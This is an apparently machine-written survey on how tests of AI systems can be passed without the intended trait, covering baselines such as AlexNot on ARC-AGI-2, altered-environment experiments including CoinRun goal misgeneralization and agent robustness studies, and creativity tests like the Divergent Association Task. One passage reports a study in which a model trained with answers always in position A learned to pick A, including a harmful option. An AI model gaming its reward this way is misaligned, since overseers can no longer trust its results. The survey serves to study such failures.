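An agent that does nothing clearly doesn't understand airline tickets, but most baselines are more open to dispute. Sanghi and Dowe noted that some readers might conclude from their results that the program was intelligent, though they also suggested that IQ tests are easy to automate because the questions don't depend on earlier answers.

Whether the Perl program's score counts against the test depends partly on which trait the test is supposed to measure. The program can continue a series it has never seen if it is of a familiar type, and a person who checks for a constant difference does much the same thing. If the trait is the ability to continue simple series, the program has it and its score is accurate. The score is a counterexample only to the claim that an IQ test measures the much broader ability that people mean by intelligence.

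*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes AlexNot, a program that Case and Danger built in 2026 to solve the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Each puzzle uses coloured grids and has a different hidden rule. The puzzles are a test of fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems efficiently. AlexNot has no neural network. It searches for short programs that reproduce the examples in a puzzle, improves the most promising ones by a process modelled on evolution, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try.

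AlexNot solved 13.33 per cent of the public puzzles, using about 30 seconds of processor time on each. Case and Danger describe this as on a par with the top three scores in the 2025 ARC Prize competition. That comparison is generous, because ARC Prize lists those scores as 24.0, 16.5 and 12.6 per cent, and they come from a private set of puzzles that the entrants could not see. The best systems have since scored much higher. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a language-model-based system that scored 87.22 per cent on the competition's public leaderboard, and *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports a winning score of 91.25 per cent on the private set.

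AlexNot's modest score still raises a problem for the method. Many researchers expected a program without neural networks to fail such a test. They could have used AlexNot as a baseline and concluded that solving 13 per cent of the puzzles requires no fluid intelligence. Case and Danger instead trust the test and conclude that AlexNot has "non-trivial fluid intelligence". Both arguments are valid. The score shows only that we can't believe both that AlexNot lacks fluid intelligence and that solving so many puzzles requires it.

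Case and Danger's reading has some support from the test's designer, François Chollet. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, quotes Chollet's view that a system that passes the first version of the test has "non-zero fluid intelligence", though passing tells us little about how intelligent it is. But a score of 13 per cent on the second version is hardly a pass, and a designer's opinion can't settle what a test measures.

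Case and Danger's definition gives them a better argument, because it requires efficiency. They accept that a program with unlimited resources could solve any puzzle with "zero intelligence" by trying everything. AlexNot takes very little computing power to run, so it can't be doing that. But some of its efficiency comes from the pattern detectors, which its builders wrote with the puzzles' basic concepts, such as movement and counting, in mind. Block would probably have given the builders much of the credit. However, the puzzles' designers chose those concepts because nearly everyone who attempts the puzzles already has them, so a program that starts with them has no obvious advantage over a person.

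Other evidence might resolve this, but more puzzles of the same kind won't. Case and Danger adapted AlexNot to find the equations behind measurements in physics, the life sciences and business, and report that it rediscovered known equations from sparse and noisy data. This is some evidence that the method is more general than a collection of tricks for grids, though they had to modify the program first. The Perl program's low scores on unfamiliar IQ tests were evidence that its method was not general.

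Rejecting a test because a simple program passes it can also be circular. If we assume that a program can't be intelligent once we understand how it works, then no program we understand could ever pass a valid test. Testers can reduce this risk by deciding which programs lack the trait before they see any scores, and by giving a reason that doesn't depend on the programs being simple. This is easy for the do-nothing agent, since it never reads the customer's request. For AlexNot, someone would have to say what fluid intelligence requires that a fast and fairly general search for rules doesn't provide.

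## Controlled experiments that change the environment after training

A baseline program can show that passing a test doesn't require the trait, but a tester usually wants to know how a particular agent passed. One way to find out is to change the agent's environment after training and see how the agent behaves.

Animal psychologists learned the value of such experiments from Clever Hans, a horse that appeared to do arithmetic at exhibitions in Germany in the early twentieth century, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans was responding to small movements his trainer made unknowingly. A horse that could calculate and a horse that could read people would have done equally well as long as they could see somebody who knew the answer. To distinguish between these abilities, Pfungst blocked Hans's view of the questioner and, in other tests,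 had people ask questions they couldn't answer themselves. Hans then usually got the answer wrong.

Later experimenters designed their tests to keep people from giving the answer away. Researchers in Leipzig tested Rico, a border collie whose owners reported that he knew more than 200 words, by putting the objects in a different room from the owner. Rico still fetched the right object about 37 times out of 40.

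Experiments on artificial agents follow the same plan. During training, some feature of the environment always accompanies the right answer, so the intended strategy and a shortcut earn equal reward. The experimenter then separates the feature from the right answer, so that the two strategies lead to different actions, and sees which strategy the agent follows. Unlike a comparison with baselines, this method doesn't require the experimenter to decide beforehand which programs lack the trait, but it does require thinking of the shortcut.

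### Current agents in altered environments

Singh, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *When Successful Strategies Fail*, tested seven language models as agents that operate a computer by typing commands. They started from tasks that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve. An automated system searched GPT-5.5's solutions for assumptions that the instructions didn't mention. For example, a solution might save a file in a certain folder, which works only if the agent has permission to write there. The system would then make the folder read-only and leave the instructions and scoring unchanged. It kept an altered task only if the old solution failed, a revised one worked, and GPT-5.5 solved the new version at least once.

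These are the results on the largest of three sets, which has 140 pairs of tasks:

| Model | Original tasks solved | Altered tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 74.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5% | 61.9% |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7% | 74.7% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4% | 74.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6% | 29.4% |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9% | 35.5% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5% | 23.6% |

The average fell from 84.1 per cent on the original tasks to 53.4 per cent on the altered ones, and GPT-5.4-mini dropped from second place to fourth. GPT-5.5 probably had an advantage, because the system discarded every altered task that GPT-5.5 never solved.

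The altered tasks also take more work, so lower scores on them don't prove that the models had used shortcuts on the originals. When Singh and colleagues told the models in advance what had changed, the models recovered 71.7 per cent of the loss on average, so most of the difficulty lay in working out what was wrong. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 both noticed the change in about 80 per cent of runs, but GPT-5.5 then revised its strategy in 77.5 per cent and Grok-4.20 in only 47.1 per cent. The original scores seem to measure how well a model completes tasks under normal conditions, and they overstate how well it adapts.

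Training can widen the gap between scores on the original and altered tasks. Ordinary training on such tasks raised the score of a small model, Qwen3-8B, from 36.3 to 56.9 per cent on the originals, but only from 7.1 to 11.1 per cent on the altered versions.

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, made a much smaller change. They renamed the actions available to an agent but kept the descriptions of what each action does. AgentLM-14b, which was trained on recordings of a stronger model using the original names, scored 61.2 on a shopping task with those names, but only 4.4 and 3.1 with two sets of new ones. GPT-3.5, which hadn't had this training, improved from 46.0 to 56.4 and 50.5. The new names therefore didn't make the task harder in general, and AgentLM-14b must have depended heavily on the old ones. The contrast isn't perfect, though, because GPT-5-mini,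 which Gu and colleagues also classify as not having had this training, fell from 36.2 to 1.25 with one of the two sets.

Agents that use websites have similar trouble. In *StressWeb* (2026), they passed 31.3 per cent of checkpoints when the rules of interaction openly departed from convention, and 26.2 per cent when they had to infer the new rules.

### Models that learn to choose option A

A change in score is easier to interpret if the experimenter knows which shortcut was available. Mishra, Sandhu and Maniyar (2026), in *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization*, turned 1,266 school mathematics problems into multiple-choice questions and trained language models on them with the correct answer always in position A. Only correct answers earned a reward, but a model could get them either by solving the problem or by choosing A. For comparison,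 they trained the same models on the same questions with the answers shuffled. They then tested all the models on 135 new questions with shuffled answers.

Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, got about 67 per cent right after the shuffled training. After training in which A was always correct, it chose A 99 per cent of the time and got about 26 per cent right, close to chance.

The model could still do much of the mathematics. It often reached the right number in its written working and then chose A anyway. A program that checked the working for the right number found this in 29 per cent of all its answers, and a language model acting as judge found it in 43 per cent. Adding either figure to the 26 per cent it got right gives 55 or 69 per cent, which is not far from the 67 per cent it scored after normal training, though some of the 26 per cent were presumably lucky. A tester who saw only the final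 score would have wrongly concluded that the model couldn't solve the problems.

The model's preference for option A also spread to other subjects. Mishra and colleagues had it choose between a harmful option and honest work, 50 times in each order. It chose the harmful option 84 per cent of the time when that was option A, and never when it was option B. If they had tested only the order with the harmful option first, the training would have seemed to have changed the model's values.

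The larger Qwen2.5 models mostly kept solving the problems after the same training. A result for one model therefore may not hold for another, even within the same family.

### CoinRun

The best-known experiment of this kind uses a video game called CoinRun. The player starts at the left of each level and must get past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels, which varied too much for a fixed list of moves to work. In every level the coin was at the far right, next to a wall.

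The trained agent reached the coin reliably. Langosco and colleagues then moved the coin to random places. The agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, usually ignoring the coin. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent's abilities carry over to the new environment while its behaviour serves a different goal. Running into monsters would have been a failure of ability instead. The agent's high training score was good evidence that it could navigate, but no evidence that it was looking for the coin.

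Even with the coin moved, an agent that runs to the right will often hit it by accident, so the score needs a baseline. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that the trained agent got the coin in 59.13 per cent of levels. That was only slightly more often than a program that chose at random among three ways of moving right, which got it in 55.50 per cent. Armstrong and colleagues think the difference probably comes from the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. They also saw the agent jump against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

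Slightly varying the coin's position during training made agents more likely to pursue it, even though great variety in the rest of the level had not. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2 per cent of the training levels, agents went for it much more often in the test, and larger shares helped further. In a separate replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that an agent trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20 per cent of each level could find coins anywhere.

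Such rare exceptions help but don't guarantee success, as *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves. The paper calls a level "distinguishing" if an agent can lose reward by pursuing the shortcut goal there. Suppose the total reward in each level lies between 0 and 1, and 2 per cent of training levels are distinguishing. An agent that always pursues the shortcut goal loses at most 1 in each distinguishing level and nothing in the others, so its average reward is within 0.02 of the best possible. Training that stops within 0.02 of the optimum may therefore produce this agent. Now suppose that 90 per cent of the levels it meets later are distinguishing, and that it loses more than 0.5 in each. Its average reward will then be more than 0.45 below the optimum. The theorem shows only that training can produce such an agent,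 and the CoinRun results suggest that real agents often do better.

Moving the coin left open whether the agent had learned to head for the end wall or just to move right. To find out, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. In all 114 runs in which the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right. But the part of the agent that estimates future reward gave its highest estimates just before the wall. So the part that chooses actions and the part that estimates reward had learned different shortcuts, and the agent had no single goal.

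### Making a game easier

The CoinRun agent skilfully did the wrong thing, which is strong evidence of a shortcut. Often, though, an agent's score only drops, and this may be because the new environment is harder. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, addressed this problem by making Atari games easier after training. In Freeway, where a chicken must cross a busy road, they stopped all the cars. In Pong, the opponent's paddle follows the ball up and down, so an agent can locate the ball by watching the paddle. The researchers made the opponent stand still whenever the ball was travelling towards the agent. This shouldn't trouble a player who watches the ball, but it lowered the agents' scores.

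Blüml and colleagues tested whether the altered games were easier by having people practise one of 15 games and then play its altered version. People did better on 13 of the altered games, slightly worse on one and clearly worse on Ms. Pac-Man, which had a new maze. The agents lost much of their score on most of the games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the standard learning algorithms they compared, lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15.

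Blüml and colleagues picked games on which most of the agents were already known to do worse, so these figures don't measure how common such failures are. Also, an agent that has only seen moving cars might fail to make sense of a road full of stationary ones. That would be a failure to generalise, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that the agent had relied on a specific shortcut like the paddle in Pong.

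### Hidden rewards in Animal-AI

Animal-AI is a three-dimensional virtual arena where researchers give artificial agents tests borrowed from animal psychology. Many of these concern object permanence, the understanding that things still exist when out of sight. An agent that fails to find a hidden reward may lack object permanence, or it may be bad at steering.

Control tasks help to separate these explanations. One test in Voudouris, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating Object Permanence in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, works as follows:

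1. The agent stands at the top of a ramp and watches a reward fall into one of 4, 8 or 12 holes in the floor.
2. In the test version, the hole hides the reward. The agent has to go down the ramp and drop into the right hole.
3. In the control version, the holes are shallow, so the reward stays in view.

If an agent passes the control but fails the test, hiding the reward probably caused the failure. If it fails both, we learn nothing about object permanence. A similar task uses three walled areas, called cups, and its control has transparent walls or no walls.

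| Agent | Holes, reward visible | Holes, reward hidden | Cups, reward visible | Cups, reward hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random agents | 8.7% | 3.3% | 12.5% | 6.7% |
| Simple rules, no memory | 58.0% | 3.9% | 41.8% | 11.5% |
| Dreamer-v3 | 70.4% | 5.7% | 1.2% | 0.0% |

The program with simple rules heads for any reward it can see, avoids danger and walks around walls. It can't remember a reward that has disappeared, so its scores fall, as they should, when the reward is hidden. Dreamer-v3, a learning algorithm that builds a model of its environment, has scores on the tasks with holes that suggest it also lacks object permanence. But this version had trained on the control tasks and not on the tests, so part of the drop may be due to unfamiliarity. On the tasks with cups, it failed even when it could see the reward, so we can't infer anything about object permanence from its score of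 zero on the hidden version.

Thirty children aged four to seven passed 73.6 per cent of the tasks they played. The program with simple rules passed 42.8 per cent, and the best of the trained agents passed 20.2 per cent. These percentages are only roughly comparable, because each child played at most 51 tasks and the agents played 4,202. An earlier study, *Direct Human-AI Comparison in the Animal-AI Environment* (Voudouris, Crosby and colleagues, 2022), compared children aged six to ten with 30 AI systems. The two groups were similar at basic navigation, but the AI systems were much worse at making detours and finding hidden objects.

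A high score with the holes or cups wouldn't prove object permanence, since an agent could go to where it last saw the reward and search from there. The 2024 study therefore includes a task adapted from experiments on chicks. A reward starts rolling to one side, the lights go out while it is still equally far from both sides, and when they come back on, the reward is behind a wall. Going to where it was last visible no longer helps. An agent could often succeed on this task by looking behind the largest wall, but that doesn't work with the holes, which have no walls, or the cups, whose walls are equally wide. An agent that does well on all three tasks can't be relying on just one of these strategies, though it could switch between them. The program without memory passed nearly half of the chick tests, so a moderate score on those tests alone is weak evidence of object permanence.

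### Inferring abilities from many tasks at once

It is hard to compare tests and controls by eye when tasks differ in many ways at once. Burden, Voudouris and colleagues (2023), in *Inferring Capabilities from Task Performance with Bayesian Triangulation*, use a statistical model they call a measurement layout, which describes how an agent's abilities and a task's demands combine to produce success. A simplified version for finding a visible reward is

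P(success) = σ(navigation ability − distance of reward) × σ(visual ability − smallness of reward)

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. It gives 0.5 when ability equals demand, 0.88 when ability is 2 higher and 0.12 when it is 2 lower. The two probabilities are multiplied because the agent needs both abilities. An agent that navigates well enough by a margin of 2 but falls short by 2 in vision has a chance of about 0.88 × 0.12, or roughly 0.1. The full model also allows for random errors, for a preference for turning left or right, and for rewards that start behind the agent.

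The researchers then use software to find the ability levels in the model that best explain an agent's successes and failures. An agent that reaches large, distant rewards but misses small, nearby ones probably has poor vision. Burden and colleagues did this for 68 agents from an Animal-AI competition, using 69 tasks. One agent, Juohmaru, passed 54 per cent of the tasks and did worse as rewards got smaller and further away. Its estimated navigation ability was 2.5 on a scale up to 5.3. Another agent, sparklemotion, passed 36 per cent, but its failures had little to do with the rewards' size or distance, and its estimated navigation ability was 0.4. For agents with middling scores, the method predicted results on unseen tasks better than the agent's average score did.

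To test the method, some of the researchers invented 30 agents with known abilities and simulated their results on object permanence tasks. The others, who hadn't seen the abilities, tried to infer them from the results and described about 75 per cent of the agents correctly. But they failed to detect the "fraudsters", agents that imitated object permanence with strategies such as going to where the reward was last visible. The model had no term for such a strategy, so it attributed the success to object permanence. The method can estimate how much each ability listed by its designers contributes to an agent's results, but it can't discover a shortcut that they left out.

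### Shortcuts that one altered environment leaves open

Changing the environment can distinguish between strategies only if they lead to different actions in the new environment. In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line placed at random in a maze. Because the line moved around during training, this agent would have passed the test that the CoinRun agent failed. The researchers then replaced the line with a red line and a yellow gem, and the agent went for the gem 89 per cent of the time. It had learned to look for something yellow, which moving the line could not have revealed. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the tester wanted, since nothing in training favoured shape over colour.

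If ten features of an environment always occur together in training, changing one of them after training can expose only the strategies that depend on that feature. Strategies that depend only on the other nine go undetected.

Altered environments also lose some of their value as tests once developers can train on them. Blüml and colleagues warn that agents may overfit to their Atari variations. When Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on a set of tasks, half of them altered, its score on new altered tasks rose from 11.1 per cent to between 27.6 and 29.5 per cent. On altered tasks from a different benchmark, its score rose only from 2.7 per cent to between 4.1 and 5.0 per cent. The model may have become better at adapting, or just more familiar with the kinds of changes that the system altering the tasks tends to make.

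Testers can avoid guessing the shortcut by searching for environments where the agent does badly. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study training methods in which an adversary picks the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. They prove that if the largest shortfall is small, the agent will do nearly as well as possible on any mixture of the available levels, whatever shortcuts exist. In their experiments, current methods of this type were more robust than ordinary training, although some agents still pursued the wrong goal. A tester could run the same kind of search on a finished agent, but it would cover only the levels the adversary can build.

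## Creativity tests designed for people and given to machines

Researchers borrowed the Animal-AI tasks from animal psychology, but to measure creativity in language models they have mostly used tests that psychologists wrote for people. Alexander wrote only of environments "intended" to reward creativity, and the same caution applies to tests intended to measure it. These tests score people and models on one scale, but comparing their creativity this way is meaningful only if the scores have the same causes in both.

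### How the tests turn answers into scores

The Alternative Uses Task, which goes back to the psychologist J. P. Guilford, asks for as many uses as possible for a common object. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* gives the example of a brick. Building a house with it is a typical answer, and using it as a paperweight is a more creative one. Testers usually work out four scores. In *Creativity and Cognitive Skills among Millennials*, where people had six minutes to think of uses for a pen, three of them worked like this:

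- Fluency was the number of uses a person gave.
- Originality was the average mark, from 1 to 5, that three raters gave those uses.
- Flexibility was the number of different categories the uses fell into, such as hair accessories.

The fourth, elaboration, measures how much detail the answers contain. Rating answers by hand is slow, so some researchers use software instead. *Are Semantic Networks Associated with Idea Originality in Artificial Creativity?* (2026) reports that one such program's scores correlated .81 with human ratings.

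Fluency is hard to interpret in a machine. The number of uses a person lists in six minutes shows how readily ideas come to them, but a language model can print hundreds in that time, and it stops when its answer is as long as the request seems to require.

The Torrance Tests of Creative Thinking are a broader set of tasks that emphasise the same four qualities. Some tasks are verbal, such as imagining the consequences of an improbable event, and others involve completing an unfinished drawing. Human raters score the answers.

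The Divergent Association Task (DAT) asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible, and a program scores the first seven valid ones without human raters. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, based on the words that tend to appear near it in a large body of text. The semantic distance between two words is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between their lists. It is close to 0 for words used in the same contexts and close to 1 for unrelated words.

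Seven words form 7 × 6 / 2 = 21 pairs, and the score is 100 times the average distance over those pairs. In the list cat, dog, hammer, justice, volcano, violin, sugar, for example, cat and dog might be 0.20 apart and each of the other 20 pairs 0.85 apart. These invented distances add up to 0.20 + 20 × 0.85 = 17.2 and average 17.2 / 21 = 0.819, so the score would be 81.9. Replacing "dog" with a word that is 0.85 from all the others would raise it to 85.

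### Picking words at random

A program that picks nouns at random from a dictionary ought to do well on the DAT, since most pairs of nouns are unrelated. Chen and Ding (2023), in *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models*, tried this with WordNet, a database of English words, and found that random lists scored higher than most people and most of the models they tested. This may be partly a flaw in the measure, because random lists contain many rare nouns, and a rare noun appears in too few texts for its measured distance from other words to be reliable.

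Nakajima, Zuiderveld and Pezzelle (2026), in *Beyond Divergent Creativity*, therefore repeated the comparison with a distance measure that is less sensitive to rare words. They drew 500 random lists and gave the test to a range of recent models, collecting 500 responses from each model for most settings. No family of models scored above the random lists at any setting. They also point out that psychologists usually define creativity as both novelty and appropriateness, while the DAT measures only novelty.

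A program that optimizes the score directly does even better. For *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?*, Schapiro, Gladstone and colleagues (2026) wrote one that starts with a random noun and keeps adding whichever noun is furthest, on average, from those it already has. Over 120 runs it averaged 94.1, compared with 78.4 for people and 81.1 for 55 language models.

The DAT may still be a reasonable test for people. A person who has just thought of "cat" finds it hard not to think of "dog", and avoiding such associations may take some of what we mean by creativity. A program that picks words from a dictionary doesn't have this problem. IQ tests fail for machines in a similar way.

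Language models might be more like people than the dictionary program, because they learned their associations from human writing. Chen and Ding tested this by also asking models simply to write ten nouns. The models tended to write related words, and chose more distant ones when given the DAT instructions. Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026), in *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, found the same for every model they checked. So the models respond to the test's instructions rather than just producing random words. But a model that had memorised a list of unrelated words would pass this check too.

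### Comparisons with people

Early results conflict. Chen and Ding found in 2023 that OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 89.1 on the Divergent Association Task (DAT), above 96.1 per cent of 8,572 people, while GPT-3.5 scored 80.8, a little above the human average. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues review one study in which people beat GPT-3.5 on the Alternative Uses Task and another, which scored the answers differently, in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both beat people. On the Torrance tests, GPT-4 scored in the top 1 per cent for originality and fluency.

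Later studies used many more people. HKU Bulletin's *Beating the Bot* (2026) describes one in which Dawei Wang, Haipeng Shen and colleagues compared the DAT scores of 10,000 people with those of 200,000 model responses. Both groups averaged about 79, but people's scores ranged from around 35 to 95 and the models' only from 70 to 85. People therefore had both the highest and the lowest scores.

Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues compared scores from 100,000 people with 500 responses from each of a wide range of models released between January 2023 and June 2025. Several models beat the average person, but none beat the average of the more creative half of the people. The team concluded that fears for creative professionals' jobs were premature.

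Newer models have probably closed that gap. GPT-5.4, the highest scorer in Schapiro and colleagues' study, averaged 91.7, about 2.1 standard deviations above the average for the people in that comparison (one standard deviation was 6.4). If a score of 89.1 beat 96 per cent of Chen and Ding's participants, 91.7 should beat at least as many. The average for all 55 models was only about 0.4 standard deviations above the human average, and that figure is approximate because the two averages use slightly different measures of distance.

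People had a clearer lead in longer pieces of writing, at least over earlier models. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues measured how widely the ideas in a text ranged, and human haikus and film synopses scored higher than GPT-4's. They note that the people who wrote these were probably skilled writers, unlike most of those who took the DAT. They also cite a study that used a version of the Torrance tests for fiction. Models' stories passed those tests between a third and a tenth as often as professional writers' stories.

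### Answers learned in training

Descriptions of these tests and many people's answers to them are all over the internet. Chen and Ding warn that a model asked for unusual uses of a brick may be repeating uses that appeared in its training data. If the model suggested a paperweight, a rater who found that original would give it the same mark whether the model invented the idea or copied it.

Nakajima and colleagues' study provides good evidence that many models were trained on descriptions of the DAT. In one condition, they didn't explain the task and only asked for ten words that "maximize the Divergent Association Task (DAT) score". Most model families did better with this request than with the ordinary instructions, which would be unlikely if their training data hadn't described the test. The models may have memorised good answers, or information about how the test works might have been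 enough to improve their word choices. Either way, the score partly reflects prior exposure to the test.

The DAT is especially open to memorised answers because the question is always the same. The tile game had the same weakness, and some language models behave almost like its replay agent. Schapiro and colleagues gave the DAT 40 times to five small models, each in a base form trained only to continue text and a tuned form trained further to follow instructions. Each run produced ten words, so a model could use up to 400 different words.

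| Model | Score, base | Score, tuned | Different words, base | Different words, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 82.0 | 84.0 | 341 | 13 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.0 | 87.6 | 331 | 236 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 79.4 | 76.1 | 298 | 120 |
| Mistral 7B | 77.2 | 81.2 | 351 | 15 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 65.5 | 77.9 | 159 | 99 |

The tuned Llama 3.2 3B used only 13 different words in 40 lists, so it gave nearly the same list every time. It still beat the average person by more than five points. GPT-5.4 repeated itself less, using about 100 different words, but "quasar" appeared in 39 of its 40 lists at the lowest randomness setting.

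To rule out both random words and fixed lists, Nakajima and colleagues devised a conditional version of the DAT. The ten nouns must differ as much as possible from one another but all relate to a cue word, which changes with each question. The researchers used 539 cues. For "unity", Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash gave words including "fragmentation", "harmony" and "coalition". A model's score counts only if its words are, on average, more closely related to the cues than random words are. All the models met this condition, and the smaller ones generally scored highest. The new version prevents both shortcuts, but a tester would still need evidence that it measures creativity.

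### Whether the correlations hold among models

The usual evidence that the DAT measures creativity in people is its correlation of .32 to .51 with the Alternative Uses Task. Schapiro and colleagues point out that this leaves open whether the Alternative Uses Task itself measures creativity. Two meta-analyses (studies that pool earlier results) found correlations of .17 and .22 between that task and self-reported creative achievement. Squaring these figures shows that the two measures share at most 5 per cent of their variation.

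Schapiro and colleagues then checked whether the tests predict how well models do creative work. They compared models' test scores with their scores on seven benchmarks of creative writing, variety of answers, new combinations of ideas and research proposals. More capable models tend to do better on many of these benchmarks, which could produce a correlation with no special link to creativity. To account for this, the researchers predicted each model's benchmark scores from its result on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam in academic subjects. They then correlated the creativity test scores with the differences between the actual and predicted benchmark scores.

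The table shows results for the DAT and the Remote Associates Test, in which the test-taker must find a word that goes with three others (such as "ice" for cream, skate and water). "Adjusted" results account for MMLU-Pro scores.

| Benchmark | DAT | DAT, adjusted | Remote Associates | Remote Associates, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing: Chatbot Arena | .49 | .39 | .62 | .15 |
| Writing: EQ-Bench | .76 | .53 | .44 | .08 |
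| Writing: Mazur | .61 | .68 | .51 | .28 |
| Variety: Hivemind | .30 | −.01 | −.24 | −.12 |
| Variety: NoveltyBench | .06 | .08 | −.02 | −.01 |
| Combining ideas: Kombine | .69 | .32 | .58 | .14 |
| Research ideas: LiveIdeaBench | .23 | .20 | .23 | .07 |

The DAT predicts creative writing fairly well, even after the adjustment. This is the best evidence that it measures something relevant in language models, and no one would have expected it from the random-word results alone. However, language models judged two of the three writing benchmarks, and the Mazur figures come from only about 20 models. The third benchmark, Chatbot Arena, uses human preferences, but its writing scores correlate .87 with MMLU-Pro, so even a test that predicted those scores perfectly would have an adjusted correlation of only √(1 − .87²), or about .49.

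None of the adjusted correlations for the Remote Associates Test is statistically significant, and in models the test seems to measure mostly general capability. Neither this test nor the Divergent Association Task (DAT) predicts how varied a model's answers are, although the DAT's instructions call for words that differ.

The conditional version of the DAT predicts scores on the three writing benchmarks less well than the original. Its correlations with them are .00, .04 and .29, none of them significant. Closing two shortcuts made the test harder to pass without creativity, but apparently did not make it a better predictor of creative work.

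### Original ideas that many models share

When raters call an idea original, they partly mean that few people would have thought of it. "Quasar", for example, is an unusual choice for a person. In Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues' data, people's most common word, "car", appeared in 1.4 per cent of their lists, while GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90 per cent of its lists. HKU Bulletin reports that random samples of 1,000 words contained 577 different words when people wrote them and 181 when models did.

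Such comparisons are a little unfair to the models because 40 lists from one model are more like repeated attempts by one person who forgets the test each time than like answers from 40 people. Bellemare-Pepin and colleagues note that a model has no memory of its earlier lists, so it has no cue to avoid repeating itself.

Comparing different models with different people is fairer. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave 22 models and 102 people the DAT, the Alternative Uses Task, and Forward Flow, which measures how far a chain of associations drifts from its starting word. For their statistical tests they kept only one model from each of seven developers, since models from the same company may resemble each other. The models matched or beat people on individual originality, but their answers were much more like one another than people's were, even after the researchers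 controlled for similarities in the answers' structure.

*IDEAFix* (2026) found the same pattern when it tried various ways of prompting models to be more creative. Some made individual ideas more novel, but the ideas from different models remained alike and leaned heavily towards digital technology. Raising the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, helps only a little. Neuroscience News' *AI "Creativity" is More Predictable Than Human Thought* reports that in Wenger and Kenett's experiments, higher temperatures made answers more varied but soon turned them into gibberish.

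Some of the sameness also appears in the work of people who use these models. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) let some writers get story ideas from a language model. Readers judged these writers' stories more creative than those of writers working alone, but the stories also resembled each other more.

What this implies about creativity is less clear. Two inventors who independently hit on the same device may both have been creative. We expect two people who solve the same equation to agree, but a fork has countless good uses, so when models from seven companies keep suggesting similar ones, the most likely explanation is that they learned from much the same text in much the same way. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also suggests this, citing the large collections of web pages that many developers share.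 If so, an answer that is rare among people may still be the obvious one for a language model. Testers who want to measure originality in models should therefore compare each answer with other models' answers as well as people's.

### The Lovelace test

Another approach is to ask where an answer came from. In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed the Lovelace test, named after Ada Lovelace because of her remark about the Analytical Engine. A machine passes if it meets three conditions:

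1. It produces something, such as a story.
2. It did so through a process it can repeat, so the result was not a hardware fault.
3. Its designers, or others with their knowledge and resources, can't explain how it produced the result from its design, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Schapiro and colleagues' word-picking program fails the test because its creators can explain every word it chooses. Block's table machine also fails, because its programmers wrote all its replies. The test therefore excludes some mimics that would pass on an ordinary score.

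The third condition is flawed because it doesn't specify how detailed an explanation has to be. Engineers can describe how they trained a language model, but they usually can't trace why it wrote one sentence instead of another. If an explanation must trace those choices, a model could pass with repetitive output, such as writing "quasar" for the fortieth time. But if a general account of its training is enough, no language model could pass, whatever it produced.

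The result also depends on how much the designers know. A machine that passed this year might fail next year with the same story because researchers had since found out how it worked. If we applied the same rule to people, progress in neuroscience could make them fail too. A designer's inability to explain an output may be evidence that nobody put the answer in by hand, but it is poor evidence of creativity, since a badly documented program is also hard to explain.

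In 2014 the computer scientist Mark Riedl proposed a version that drops this condition. A human judge asks for a particular kind of work, such as a story, and sets requirements for it. For example, the judge might ask for a ghost story with no characters in which the ending comes first. If the machine succeeds, the judge can add more requirements. A machine that relied on stored stories would soon have none that fit, much as a replay agent fails when the pattern varies. But the test now depends on the judge's opinion, and a machine may be good at meeting odd requirements without having many ideas of its own.

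### A mathematical discovery

Evidence from outside the tests avoids some of these problems. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic released a solution to the invariant subspace problem. An internal research version of its model Claude had found the solution. Kowal (2026) notes in *Claude rzuca wyzwanie matematyce* that mathematicians had struggled with the problem for decades.

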